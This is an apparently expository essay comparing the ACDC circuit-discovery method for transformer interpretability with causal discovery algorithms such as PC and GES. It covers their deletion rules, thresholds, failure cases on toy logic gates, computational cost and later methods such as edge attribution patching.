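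The two tracr tasks seem to contradict this, but their networks are unusual. Tracr turns a short program directly into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly how the resulting network works. One network calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x, and the other reverses a list. Neither produces a probability distribution, so the score is the distance between the network's answer and the right one. Nearly all the weights and activations in these networks are zero, which makes zero a natural value for an unused connection. Trained language models are not like this, and Conmy and colleagues advised against zero ablation for them despite the perfect scores.

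For the trained models, the AUC is only as reliable as the known circuit. The reconstructed IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with the full model's 4.11, and its KL divergence from the model is 0.44. The Greater-Than circuit is closer, with a divergence of 0.078, but Conmy and colleagues had to judge which early connections to include. They acknowledged that people had probably missed some important edges in these circuits and included some unnecessary ones, so ACDC's score falls when it corrects one of these mistakes.

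### How ACDC compared with two other methods

The 2023 paper also tested two existing methods that it adapted for finding circuits. Both work mainly with whole components, not individual edges.

Subnetwork Probing gives each component a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. At 1 the component produces its normal output, at 0 it produces its corrupted output, and in between it produces a mixture. The method adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent, changing them repeatedly in small steps to improve an objective that rewards predictions close to the full model's and penalises the number of components in use. At the end, each mask becomes either 0 or 1. A stronger penalty gives a smaller circuit, much as a higher τ does.

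Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) estimates how much each component matters without patching it. For a component with output C(x) on the original prompt and C(x′) on the corrupted one, the importance is the average over prompts of

|(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C|.

The derivative measures how quickly the score F changes as the component's output changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the two outputs estimates how much patching would change the score. This estimate is accurate if the score changes roughly linearly between the two outputs. HISP then keeps the components with the highest importance.

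Version 2 of the ACDC paper reported average AUCs of 0.692 for Subnetwork Probing, 0.596 for ACDC and 0.407 for HISP. In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) quote the first two figures and call ACDC's results relatively poor. Atkinson thinks the ACDC paper's main contribution is the idea that researchers can automate the search for circuits and check the results against known ones.

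The average AUCs in version 2 of the paper are a weak basis for ranking ACDC against Subnetwork Probing. Most of the gap between the two methods came from the docstring task, where ACDC's AUC was 0.434 and Subnetwork Probing's was 0.937. On the other four tasks, ACDC averaged about 0.64 and Subnetwork Probing about 0.63. Using logit difference instead of KL divergence raised ACDC's docstring AUC to 0.972. The paper's figures also changed between versions. For example, ACDC's AUC for IOI with KL divergence and zero ablation rose from 0.226 in version 2 to 0.539 in version 4.

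ACDC appears to have been more sensitive than Subnetwork Probing to the choice of score. In version 2, changing the score from KL divergence to the task metric reduced ACDC's AUC on Greater-Than from 0.883 to 0.461, while Subnetwork Probing's rose from 0.820 to 0.848. On IOI, ACDC's AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.589 and Subnetwork Probing's from 0.888 to 0.837.

Another experiment did not need a known circuit. Conmy and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with 305 edges that could continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model would predict B the next time it reached A. They measured how well each method's circuits preserved this ability for a given number of edges. ACDC did slightly better than the other methods among circuits with more than 20 edges.

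The 2023 comparison then tested the methods on a reset network, a copy of the model with its weights shuffled so that it could no longer do the task. A method that still finds a circuit for the task in such a network could probably invent one elsewhere. All three methods did much better on the trained network than on the reset one. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing had some success on the reset network with zero ablation, and Subnetwork Probing had some even with corrupted inputs. This is the clearest evidence for ACDC in the comparison, although it comes from one small model.

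### How long ACDC takes

The main IOI run took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. It used 50 prompts and treated each attention head as a single node, which made the graph much smaller than one with separate nodes for queries, keys and values. Runs that recovered large circuits could take hours.

One likely reason is that a low threshold leaves more components connected to the output. When a component has lost all its outgoing edges, a program can delete its incoming edges without testing them, because removing them cannot change the output. The program can skip fewer tests when the circuit is large.

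The size of the model matters even more. As Atkinson and Prakash explain, ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. A larger model usually has more edges and takes longer to run, so ACDC takes longer for both reasons.

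## Which steps of the two procedures correspond?

The PC algorithm and ACDC both start from a full graph, delete edges one at a time and never put one back. Most of the other steps differ because the PC algorithm has to discover an unknown graph, while ACDC receives the network's true graph and has to find the edges that matter for one behaviour.

GPT-2 Small shows how different these goals are. Its 144 heads, 12 MLPs, embeddings and output make 158 nodes, which form 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer cannot feed into each other, which rules out 792 pairs and leaves the 11,611 edges of the computational graph. If the PC algorithm analysed the activations of all 158 nodes without error, it would delete the edges between those 792 pairs and keep the other 11,611, producing a diagram that anyone can draw from the network's design. ACDC starts from that diagram, and its main IOI run deleted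 so many edges that only nine heads remained.

### The steps side by side

| Step | PC algorithm | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting graph | Every pair of variables joined | The network's computational graph |
| Evidence used | A stored table of data, normally observations | New runs of the network with patched edges |
| Deletion rule | Delete if the pair tests as independent given some set of neighbours | Delete if the KL divergence rises by less than τ |
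| Held fixed during a test | The variables in the conditioning set | Deleted edges, at their corrupted values |
| Direction of edges | Worked out at the end, as far as possible | Known from the start |
| Stopping point | No variable has enough neighbours for a larger set | Every edge has had its turn |
| Output | A class of graphs with the same independences | One subgraph |

Holding something fixed means different things in the two procedures. To test rain and transport given harvest, the PC algorithm in effect compares fields with similar harvests. It changes nothing in any field, but the comparison can create a dependence. For example, rain and fertiliser were independent across all fields but had a partial correlation of −0.37 given the harvest. ACDC reruns every prompt with corrupted values on some edges and recomputes the later components. It never selects prompts by how the network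 processed them, so it cannot create a dependence in this way.

ACDC has no conditioning sets, and the closest counterpart is the current circuit, H, which determines which other edges carry their normal values while ACDC tests a given edge. The PC algorithm may try many conditioning sets for the same pair of variables, and it deletes the edge between them if any one set makes them independent. ACDC tests each edge against a single H and keeps or removes the edge based on that result.

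Earlier deletions also affect later tests differently in the two procedures. In the PC algorithm, they determine which tests still have to be run but don't change the results. For example, the partial correlation of rain and harvest given transport is 0.31 no matter which edges have been deleted. In ACDC, each deletion leaves one more edge corrupted for the rest of the run, so it can change the result of every later test.

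Even if every measurement is exact, ACDC's circuit can therefore depend on the order of the tests, whereas the PC algorithm would find the same skeleton in any order. ACDC has to work backwards from the output, but its rules don't specify the order in which it tests the edges into each node. Conmy and colleagues' program starts with the later layers by default. In their experiment with the two-layer transformer, they got better results when they also took the heads within each layer in increasing numerical order. The first version of their paper lists this sensitivity as a limitation and describes the order as hard to tune.

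The final stage of the PC algorithm, which uses separating sets and Meek's rules to work out the directions of edges, has no counterpart in ACDC. ACDC starts with a graph whose edges already have directions, and it needs those directions to work backwards through the components.

### What more data does to α and τ

The main setting is α in the PC algorithm and τ in ACDC. Raising α usually makes the PC algorithm keep more edges, while raising τ usually makes ACDC keep fewer. The procedures also differ in how they behave as the amount of data grows, and this difference is more important.

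The significance level α controls how the PC algorithm deals with sampling error. With 100 fields, one conditioning variable and an α of 0.05, it deletes an edge if the absolute partial correlation is below about 0.20. An α of 0.001 raises that cut-off to about 0.32, which is why the algorithm deleted the true edge between rain and harvest. With 10,000 fields, the cut-offs fall to about 0.02 and 0.03, and a partial correlation of 0.31 would be well above either one.

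As explained earlier, α has to shrink as the data grow, because a fixed α leaves a lasting risk of false edges. For a fixed set of variables, Kalisch and Bühlmann show that any schedule of the form

α = 2[1 − Φ(D√(n / ln n))]

is suitable, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and D is any positive number. Two researchers who choose different values of D may get different skeletons from 100 fields, but under the algorithm's assumptions they will both arrive at the true one in the end.

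The threshold τ is a cut-off on the size of an effect. Extra prompts give a better estimate of how much deleting an edge raises the divergence, but ACDC still compares that estimate with the same τ. In the earlier example of a network with six edges, deleting the edge from the embeddings to the MLP raised the divergence by 0.04. Even if a million prompts confirmed this figure exactly, a τ of 0.05 would delete the edge and a τ of 0.03 would keep it. More data cannot determine the right τ, because the researcher has to decide how small an effect to ignore.

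ACDC has no equivalent of PC's significance level α. It averages the divergence over its prompts (50 in the main IOI run) and compares the change in that average with the threshold τ, without accounting for sampling error.

### ACDC as a search for a low score

ACDC's deletion rule can be rewritten using a single score for the whole circuit:

J(H) = D(G‖H) + τ|H|,

where |H| is the number of edges in H. Every edge adds τ to the score, and every departure from the full model's predictions adds to it as well. Removing one edge changes the score by

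J(H_new) − J(H) = [D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H)] − τ.

ACDC considers one edge at a time and deletes it if the deletion raises the divergence by less than τ, which is equivalent to lowering J. It is therefore a greedy search for a circuit with a low J.

In the six-edge example, τ was 0.05, so the full network started with a score of 0 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.30. The three deletions lowered the score to 0.26, 0.23 and then 0.22. Deleting the edge from the MLP to the output first would have raised the score to 1.20, and ACDC kept that edge.

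ACDC must do more than minimise KL divergence, though an appendix to the first version of the ACDC paper describes it that way. The full network already has a divergence of zero, so a procedure that only minimised divergence could stop before deleting anything. The penalty of τ per edge makes a smaller circuit preferable.

Conmy and colleagues do not write down J, but in the first version of their paper they divide the method into a space of circuits, a way of evaluating them and a search algorithm. They also judge circuits by the two quantities that J adds together, divergence and number of edges. A circuit is Pareto-optimal if no other circuit does better on one of these without doing worse on the other. The circuit with the lowest possible J is always Pareto-optimal. In the first version's experiment on the two-layer transformer, ACDC found 15 of the 19 circuits that were Pareto-optimal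 among those the three methods produced under zero ablation. With corrupted inputs it found 9 of 21, the same number as Subnetwork Probing.

The score also helps to explain a problem with one of the alternative rules considered in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. That rule deletes an edge only if a task metric changes little in either direction. As the paper points out, the rule does not optimise any quantity that can be measured for every circuit, so there is no simple way to judge the result.

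ACDC is not guaranteed to find the lowest J. Checking every circuit is infeasible, since 11,611 edges allow 2^11,611 circuits. A single pass can even miss improvements that need only one more deletion. For example, ACDC may keep a component's outgoing edge and later remove all of that component's incoming edges. Deleting the outgoing edge would then lower J by τ without changing the divergence, but ACDC does not retest edges.

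### Greedy Equivalence Search

Score-based methods of causal discovery also look for the graph with the best score, but they maximize the score rather than minimize it. One of the best known is Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), a two-phase greedy search. In *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, Chickering (2002) proved that GES finds the right structure in the limit of large samples, under assumptions similar to those of the PC algorithm. Like the PC algorithm, GES returns a class of graphs that imply the same independences.

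GES starts with no edges. In the forward phase, it repeatedly adds the edge that raises the score most, until no addition helps. In the backward phase, which is the part that resembles ACDC, it repeatedly deletes the edge whose removal raises the score most, until no deletion helps.

A common score for GES is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC). In the form given by Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, it is

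BIC = log-likelihood − (λ/2) × ln n × number of parameters.

The log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, n is the number of observations, and λ is 1 in the original criterion. Nazaret and Blei call this weight α, but it is not a significance level. The number of parameters is usually the number of edges, so each edge adds a fixed penalty, as in J.

The backward phase can delete an edge if the log-likelihood falls by less than (λ/2) ln n, or, per observation, by less than

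λ ln n / (2n).

The fall per observation estimates how much further, in KL divergence, the model moves from the true distribution. The rule therefore has the same form as ACDC's, with this expression in place of τ. Unlike τ, the expression shrinks towards zero as the data grow. With λ at 1, it is 0.023 for 100 observations and less than 0.0005 for 10,000. In this respect, GES is closer to the PC algorithm than to ACDC.

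GES and the PC algorithm can also make similar decisions about a single edge. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, deleting an edge from X to Y lowers the log-likelihood by −(n/2) ln(1 − r²), where r is the partial correlation of X and Y given the other direct causes of Y in the current graph. With 100 observations, the BIC favours the deletion if the absolute value of r is below about 0.21, close to the PC algorithm's cut-off of about 0.20 with an α of 0.05. However, the PC algorithm looks for any set that makes two variables independent, whereas GES compares the current graph with the same graph minus one edge. ACDC makes the same comparison as GES, which is the main reason to group it with score-based methods.

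GES could start its backward phase from a complete graph, as the PC algorithm does, and Chickering and Meek (2015) note in *Selective Greedy Equivalence Search* that its large-sample guarantee would still hold. They doubt that this would work well in practice, particularly with categorical data, because estimating such a large model takes a lot of data. ACDC avoids this difficulty because training has already fixed the network's weights. The deletion-only search in *Causal Inference Under Interference And Network Uncertainty* (2019) is closer still to ACDC. It starts from a complete graph that can contain undirected edges, and with enough data it finds the right graph if the score is consistent, meaning that the right graph eventually scores best as the amount of data grows.

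With limited data, greedy search can fail even when the score is good. Nazaret and Blei ran GES on simulated datasets of 10,000 observations each and compared the scores of the graphs it returned with those of the true graphs. The true graphs consistently scored higher, so GES had not found the highest-scoring graphs. It also returned too many edges, especially when the true graph was dense. Their improved method prioritizes deletions from the start, and it can force the removal of a suspicious edge and continue the search without it. It recovered the true graphs more accurately than GES and was about ten times faster.

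The same check can be applied to ACDC using the docstring results in the previous section. With τ at 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges and had a divergence of 0.33, so its score was

0.33 + 0.005 × 258 = 1.62.

At the same τ, the 98-edge circuit from the logit difference run scores 1.16, and the 37-edge circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak suggested scores about 1.29. If all the divergences come from the same prompts as the search, ACDC missed at least two circuits that score better by its own standard. The 98-edge circuit has 160 fewer edges than ACDC's, and its divergence is only 0.34 higher, or about 0.002 per edge removed.

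A lower J does not always mean a more useful circuit, though. The 37-edge circuit favours wrong names on average, while ACDC's 258-edge circuit completes the task. A perfect search for the lowest J would still rank the 37-edge circuit above ACDC's.

### Regression, pruning and experiments

Backward elimination, a method for choosing variables in regression, is older than both the PC algorithm and ACDC and follows much the same outline. To predict the harvest from 20 measurements, a statistician might start with a model that uses all of them, drop the least useful one, refit the model and repeat until every remaining measurement is useful enough to keep.

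The refitting is an important difference from ACDC, which never changes a weight. If temperature and sunshine are closely correlated, the model can drop sunshine and give temperature a larger coefficient. GES also re-estimates its parameters for each graph. In ACDC, later components can react to the corrupted values they receive, but the weights cannot adjust to compensate for the deleted edge. This suits ACDC's purpose, which is to find out how the trained network works, not how well a retrained one could do.

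Conmy and colleagues compare ACDC with neural network pruning, which removes weights or whole components, usually to make a network faster or smaller. Many pruning methods adjust the remaining weights afterwards. Pruning typically replaces what it removes with zeros so that a program can skip that part of the calculation. ACDC instead uses values from a corrupted input, which saves no computation because the program has to run the network on that input to obtain them.

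Some methods of causal discovery use experiments as well as observations. Frederick Eberhardt has studied how many experiments researchers need to identify a causal graph. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011), by Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann, extends GES to data from interventions. Their method, GIES, also has a backward phase that deletes edges until no deletion improves the score. Given results from the hormone treatment described earlier, it could rule out the graph in which height causes age.

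GIES has more in common with ACDC than the PC algorithm does, because it uses both interventions and a score. Unlike ACDC, it has to find an unknown graph, and its interventions act on whole variables. ACDC can patch a single edge, which is like making a child's height respond as if she were nine while her vocabulary responds as if she were six, something no experiment could do.

### How much work each procedure does

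On the 158-node graph of GPT-2 Small, ACDC needs at most 11,611 evaluations, one for each edge. The PC algorithm would begin with 12,403 tests that condition on nothing. If these removed no edges, it would have 156 possible conditioning variables for each pair, and the next round could take

12,403 × 156 = 1,934,868 tests.

A round with two conditioning variables could take about 150 million tests. These are worst cases, and the PC algorithm would need far fewer if it deleted many edges early.

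A single test takes much less computation in the PC algorithm than in ACDC. When the PC algorithm uses partial correlations, it calculates the ordinary correlations once and stores them. Each test with one conditioning variable then takes perhaps a dozen arithmetic operations, so all 1.9 million tests would take around 25 million. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters and uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so processing one token takes about ten times as much arithmetic as all those tests together. An ACDC evaluation has to process every token of every prompt. With 50 prompts, 11,611 evaluations mean running a prompt through the network about 580,000 times.

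This estimate understates the work the PC algorithm would require. It leaves out running the network to collect the data. Each component of GPT-2 Small also produces a vector of 768 numbers at each token position, and testing whether vectors are independent takes more work than testing single numbers.

The computation needed for each evaluation is also a good reason for ACDC to make only one pass. A version that followed GES would find the best deletion, make it, and then search for the next best. GES can reuse much of its earlier work because Chickering and Meek assume a score that is a sum of separate terms, one for each variable and its direct causes. Deleting the edge from rain to harvest changes only the harvest term. ACDC's divergence depends on the output of the entire network and isn't a sum of such terms, so a version that followed GES would have to retest every remaining edge after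 each deletion.

On 11,611 edges, the best-first version could take up to 67 million evaluations. The main IOI run took eight minutes, or about 24 evaluations a second if it tested every edge. At that speed, 67 million evaluations would take about a month.

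## When does each procedure remove an edge it should keep?

The PC algorithm and ACDC can both delete an edge that belongs in the graph, even if every measurement is exact. The PC algorithm does this when two variables look independent although one affects the other. ACDC does it when removing the edge changes the circuit's output little or not at all on the chosen prompts. Three very small networks illustrate the difference. Their correct graphs are obvious, and readers can work through each step by hand.

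The inputs to these networks are fair coin flips, with values of 0 or 1. The PC algorithm receives a table in which every combination of inputs is equally common, and its tests make no mistakes. ACDC uses zero ablation, so removing an edge sets the value it carries to 0. This has the same effect here as a corrupted input in which every coin shows 0. The score is the mean squared error,

error = average of (full network's output − circuit's output)²,

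and ACDC deletes an edge if the error rises by less than τ, which is 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

### An OR gate

An OR gate has two inputs, x and y, and its output o is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The correct graph is x → o ← y. The PC algorithm runs five tests:

| Pair | Given | Finding | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | nothing | independent coin flips | deleted |
| x, o | nothing | o is always 1 if x is 1, and half the time if x is 0 | kept |
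| y, o | nothing | the same, with y in place of x | kept |
| x, o | y | o equals x whenever y is 0 | kept |
| y, o | x | o equals y whenever x is 0 | kept |

The separating set for x and y is empty, so the algorithm marks o as a collider and recovers the whole graph.

ACDC's result depends on which inputs it uses:

| Inputs used | Edge tested | Error before | Error without the edge | Edge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
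| (1,1) only | x → o | 0 | 0 | deleted |
| (1,1) only | y → o | 0 | 1 | kept |
| all four | x → o | 0 | 0.25 | kept |
| all four | y → o | 0 | 0.25 | kept |

When both inputs are 1, either is enough to produce the output, so ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other. With all four inputs, deleting x → o alone gives the wrong output for (1,0), and deleting y → o alone gives the wrong output for (0,1), so either deletion causes an error of 0.25. ACDC keeps both edges if τ is at most 0.25. If τ is above 0.25 but at most 0.5, it deletes the first edge it tests and keeps the second, because deleting the second as well would raise the error from 0.25 to 0.75. If τ is above 0.5, it deletes both.

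Conmy and colleagues built the (1,1) case into a toy transformer with one layer, two attention heads and an MLP that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where x and y are the outputs of the two heads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They used zero ablation and a single prompt on which both heads output 1. ACDC found only one of the two inputs to the gate. Subnetwork Probing also found one, along with several components that play no part, and Conmy and colleagues could not explain some of these extras.

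HISP found neither head because it relies on derivatives. With both heads at 1, the number inside the ReLU is −1. A small change to either head leaves that number negative, so the output stays the same and HISP gives both heads an importance of zero.

Conmy and colleagues say this problem has many easy fixes, but they thought it more important to study real language models, where it is less clear which improvements would help. One fix for the toy gate is to use all four inputs. In a trained model, though, the researcher chooses the prompts, not the outputs of individual heads, and the task may have no natural prompt that activates one head without the other.

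### An XOR gate

An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The correct graph is again x → o ← y, but this time the PC algorithm deletes every edge in its first three tests. It finds that x and y are independent. It also finds that x and o are independent, because o is 1 half the time whether x is 0 or 1, and the same is true of y and o. A test of x and o given y would have revealed the connection, because o equals x when y is 0 and the opposite of x when y is 1. The algorithm never runs that test because it has already deleted the edge between x and o.

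ACDC keeps both of this gate's input edges if τ is at most 0.5. Without x → o, the output is y, which is wrong whenever x is 1, so the error rises from 0 to 0.5. Deleting y → o instead would raise the error by the same amount. With a higher τ, ACDC deletes both edges, because the circuit is right only half the time after the first deletion and the second makes it no worse.

The choice of inputs still matters. On (0,0) alone, zero ablation changes nothing and ACDC deletes both edges.

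The PC algorithm's failure on XOR is a violation of causal faithfulness, because the independences come from the coin flips balancing out and not from the structure of the graph. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) shows that the failure persists even if random noise sometimes flips the output. The failure depends on the coins being fair. If each coin showed 1 in 60% of flips, o would be 1 in 60% of cases when x is 0 and in 40% when x is 1, and with enough data the algorithm would keep both edges.

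Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption under which a procedure also checks whether a variable depends on two others jointly. This check can detect the link among x, y and o, but it can't show which of the three is the output, because each is the XOR of the other two. ACDC starts with the direction of each edge, so it doesn't have this problem.

### A copying chain

In the last network, m copies x and o copies m, so the correct graph is x → m → o. The network's design also includes an edge from x to o, but o does not use the input from that edge, as often happens in transformers.

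ACDC works backwards from o:

| Edge tested | Error before | Error without the edge | Edge |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| m → o | 0 | 0.5 | kept |
| x → o | 0 | 0 | deleted |
| x → m | 0 | 0.5 | kept |

It finds the correct chain for any τ up to 0.5, and it would do so if it tested x → o first.

In the PC algorithm's data, the three variables are identical columns. Each pair is perfectly correlated, so the first three tests delete no edges. The problem arises in the tests that condition on one variable. Knowing m determines both x and o, so x and o are independent given m, which is correct. But by the same reasoning, x and m are independent given o, and m and o are independent given x. The usual partial correlation test can't run on these data because its formula gives 0/0. A test that compares counts would accept independence every time, because there is no variation within any group.

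Which edge survives depends on the order of the columns. Suppose that m comes first, followed by x and o. The algorithm tests m and x given o and deletes their edge. It next deletes the edge between o and m, because they are independent given x. Only the edge between x and o is left, and since neither now has another neighbour to condition on, the search stops. The full set of results is:

| First column | Edges deleted | Edge left |
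|---|---|---|
| x | x – m, x – o | m – o |
| m | x – m, m – o | x – o |
| o | x – o, m – o | x – m |

The algorithm always loses at least one true edge. If m comes first, it loses both and keeps the false one.

ACDC succeeds because it can create situations that never occur in the data. When it sets the value on the edge from m to o to zero while x is 1, the copies no longer agree, so which one o depends on can be determined from the output. More observational data wouldn't help, because x, m and o always match.

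### Determinism in real networks

Every activation in a transformer is a deterministic function of the prompt. If the same prompt goes through GPT-2 Small twice, every head and MLP produces the same values, apart from tiny rounding differences. The model may choose its next word at random, but only after it has computed its output. In the farming example, by contrast, rain and fertiliser did not fully determine the harvest, because pests also affected it.

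Some deterministic systems, such as the OR gate, cause no difficulty. But suppose another component, p, reads the gate's output and adds some noise. The PC algorithm correctly removes the edges from x and y to p, because both are independent of p given o. It then tests o and p given x and y. Since x and y determine o, o cannot vary once they are fixed and so cannot help predict p. The algorithm therefore deletes the true edge from o to p. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which X determines Y and Y influences Z. The PC algorithm leaves Z with no edges.

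In a transformer, the embeddings correspond to x and y. Given the embeddings, the output of every head and MLP is fixed, so all of them are independent of one another, and the PC algorithm would start deleting edges between components that do feed into each other. The previous section's comparison, in which error-free tests recover all 11,611 edges of GPT-2 Small, assumed causal faithfulness. The model's real activations violate that assumption, so researchers could not expect to recover the network's design by running the PC algorithm on them. Leaving out the embeddings would not solve the problem, because they would then be a hidden common cause of everything else.

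Activations that nearly determine each other are also a concern. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), near-deterministic relations are likely inside vectors whose entries are almost indistinguishable, such as measurements from neighbouring points on a climate grid. The 768 numbers that a GPT-2 Small component produces at each position could contain similar redundancy.

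*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) traces attempts to deal with this problem back to 1996, when Richard Scheines and others considered removing any variable determined by others and recovering the graph of the rest. In a transformer, this would remove every component except the embeddings. A 2012 method by Jan Lemeire and others adds tests to the PC algorithm to detect when two variables carry the same information about a third, as x and m do about o in the copying chain. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) lists "pseudo-independent relations" and "equivalent edges" as two ways directly linked variables can test as independent. These appear to correspond to the XOR gate and the copying chain, respectively.

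Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues developed another method in *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm*, with nuclear safety in mind, where missing a dependence could be serious. It looks for variables that others determine and combines independence tests with a greedy search. The Tetrad manual's *PCD* page describes a variant of the PC algorithm, based on a 2007 chapter by Clark Glymour, with safeguards for variables that are exact or almost exact functions of others. Li, Dai and colleagues find in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that score-based methods can cope with such relations if they use an exact search for the best graph. ACDC resembles score-based methods, but its search is greedy, and it avoids the problem of deterministic relations mainly by intervening.

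Philosophers of science have debated whether the PC algorithm can identify the parts of a mechanism that make up a phenomenon, a question close to circuit discovery. *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* argues that the algorithm is too unreliable for this, because the relation between parts and whole creates deterministic dependencies that commonly violate its assumptions. The risk of false positives was severe even in two benchmark experiments that were otherwise as favourable to the algorithm as possible. *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm* addresses this objection and attributes failures of causal faithfulness to cancelling effects or to "certain kinds of deterministic relations". The OR gate shows that the restriction to certain kinds is right, but a transformer contains many relations of those kinds.

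### How the order of the tests changes the result

With perfect tests and causal faithfulness, the PC algorithm finds the same skeleton regardless of the order of its tests. The copying chain violates causal faithfulness, so the order matters there even with perfect tests. In ordinary data, when the order changes the skeleton, the cause is usually a test that gave the wrong result.

*Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* gives an example with five variables in which X₂ and X₄ have no direct link and are independent given X₁ and X₃. The algorithm has already deleted the edge between X₁ and X₂, and a mistaken test suggests that X₃ and X₄ are independent given X₁ and X₅. If the algorithm tests X₂ and X₄ first, it correctly deletes their edge. But if it deletes the edge between X₃ and X₄ first, neither X₂ nor X₄ has both X₁ and X₃ as neighbours, so the algorithm never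 runs the test that would have removed the false edge between X₂ and X₄.

Small accidents like this add up in large datasets. The same paper ran the PC algorithm on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast organisms, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run found about 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared in every ordering, but about 2,000 of the edges in a typical run appeared in half of the orderings or fewer. The paper then used the graphs to rank the effects of genes on each other and compared the rankings with gene knockout experiments. Some orderings gave much better rankings than others, and a few did no better than random guessing.

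Diego Colombo and Marloes Maathuis, who did this work, proposed a simple change called PC-stable. PC-stable records every variable's neighbours before it starts on conditioning sets of a new size, and it uses those lists until it has finished with that size. Deleting an edge therefore can't affect which other tests it runs at that size, and the skeleton is the same for every ordering of the variables. The order can still affect the arrows, so they proposed further changes to prevent this. One is to mark a shared neighbour of two variables as a collider only if it is in fewer than half of the sets that separate them. In simulations, the modified algorithms performed about as well as the originals on small problems and better on large ones.

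PC-stable removes order dependence, but the resulting graph can still be wrong. On the copying chain, it tests each pair of variables given the third and deletes all three edges.

ACDC's results can depend on order even without a mistake or violated assumption, as the OR gate with inputs of (1,1) shows. The numbers given to heads within a layer are arbitrary labels, so there is no obvious reason to expect the numerical order that worked better in the two-layer transformer to work best in another model.

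One could imitate PC-stable by testing every edge in the full network and then making all the deletions at once. The order would no longer matter, but the procedure would delete both inputs to the OR gate, because each is unnecessary while the other is present, and the output would change from 1 to 0. ACDC keeps the second input because it updates the circuit after every deletion. Running ACDC in both orders and combining the circuits would work better for the gate, since it would recover both inputs. A large network has too many possible orders to try them all, but a few runs might reveal some of the alternative circuits.

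### Components that cancel each other

Effects that cancel can also lead to wrong deletions. Marx and colleagues describe a classic example in which the contraceptive pill directly increases the risk of thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, pill use and thrombosis are independent, and the PC algorithm deletes the edge between them. Because the separating set is empty, it then marks pregnancy as a collider and wrongly directs an edge from thrombosis to pregnancy.

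Exact cancellation almost never occurs if the strengths of the effects vary freely. But a near cancellation can have the same result in a limited sample, and Marx and colleagues cite research that found that this happens surprisingly often.

ACDC can detect an exact cancellation, because patching one route stops it from cancelling the other. Suppose m copies x, as before, but the output is now m − x, which is always zero. Deleting any of the three edges raises the error to 0.5, so ACDC keeps them all. ACDC has more difficulty with components that only partly offset others.

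In the IOI task, some attention heads in GPT-2 Small, called name movers, promote the correct name. The earlier study of this circuit also found negative name movers, which suppress it. An accurate description of the model should include these heads, even though removing them improves the model's performance on the task.

An example with invented numbers shows how ACDC can remove such a head. Suppose John and Mary are the only possible answers and the model's logit difference is 4, made up of 6 from helpful heads and −2 from a negative one. Deleting the negative head from the full model raises the logit difference to 6 and the KL divergence from 0 to about 0.020. ACDC would delete the head at τ = 0.0575, the threshold used in the main IOI run, but keep it at τ = 0.00398.

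If ACDC has already deleted some helpful heads and reduced the logit difference to 2.5, the divergence is about 0.034. Deleting the negative head then raises the logit difference to 4.5, closer to the full model's 4, and the divergence falls to about 0.002. ACDC would delete the head at any positive τ, because this deletion offsets the error from the earlier ones.

ACDC's main IOI run found no negative name movers. The first version of the ACDC paper describes a run with τ reduced to 0.03, which added many less important heads but still no negative name movers. Two negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, appeared in the 443-edge circuit found at τ = 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the main run's value. When ACDC maximised the logit difference instead, which rewards removing such heads, it did not find them at any threshold.

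## Have later circuit-finding methods used causal discovery algorithms?

Most circuit-finding methods since ACDC have not used causal discovery algorithms. The best-known ones draw on neural network pruning and on techniques for explaining predictions, and most no longer delete edges one at a time. A few researchers have applied causal discovery algorithms to transformers, but mainly to find links between words or learned features, not between heads and MLPs. No one seems to have published results from running the PC algorithm itself on a transformer's components.

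### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed a faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass (which calculates derivatives).

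For an edge from u to v, the estimated change in the score L is

ΔL = (u_corr − u_clean) · ∂L/∂input(v),

where u_clean and u_corr are u's outputs on the original prompt and the corrupted input. The derivative comes from the run on the original prompt. This is a first-order approximation, which means it assumes that L changes in a straight line as the edge's value moves from u_clean to u_corr.

One backward pass is enough because the input to v is a sum. Equal small changes to different terms in the sum have the same effect on L, so every edge into v can use the same derivative. A program can therefore score all of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges from one difference per component and one derivative per input, counting each head's query, key and value as separate inputs.

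EAP averages each edge's score over a set of prompts, ranks the edges by the absolute value of that average, and keeps the top k. It applies the HISP formula to edges instead of components. Because no edge's score depends on which other edges have been removed, EAP does not delete edges in sequence, and its result cannot depend on deletion order.

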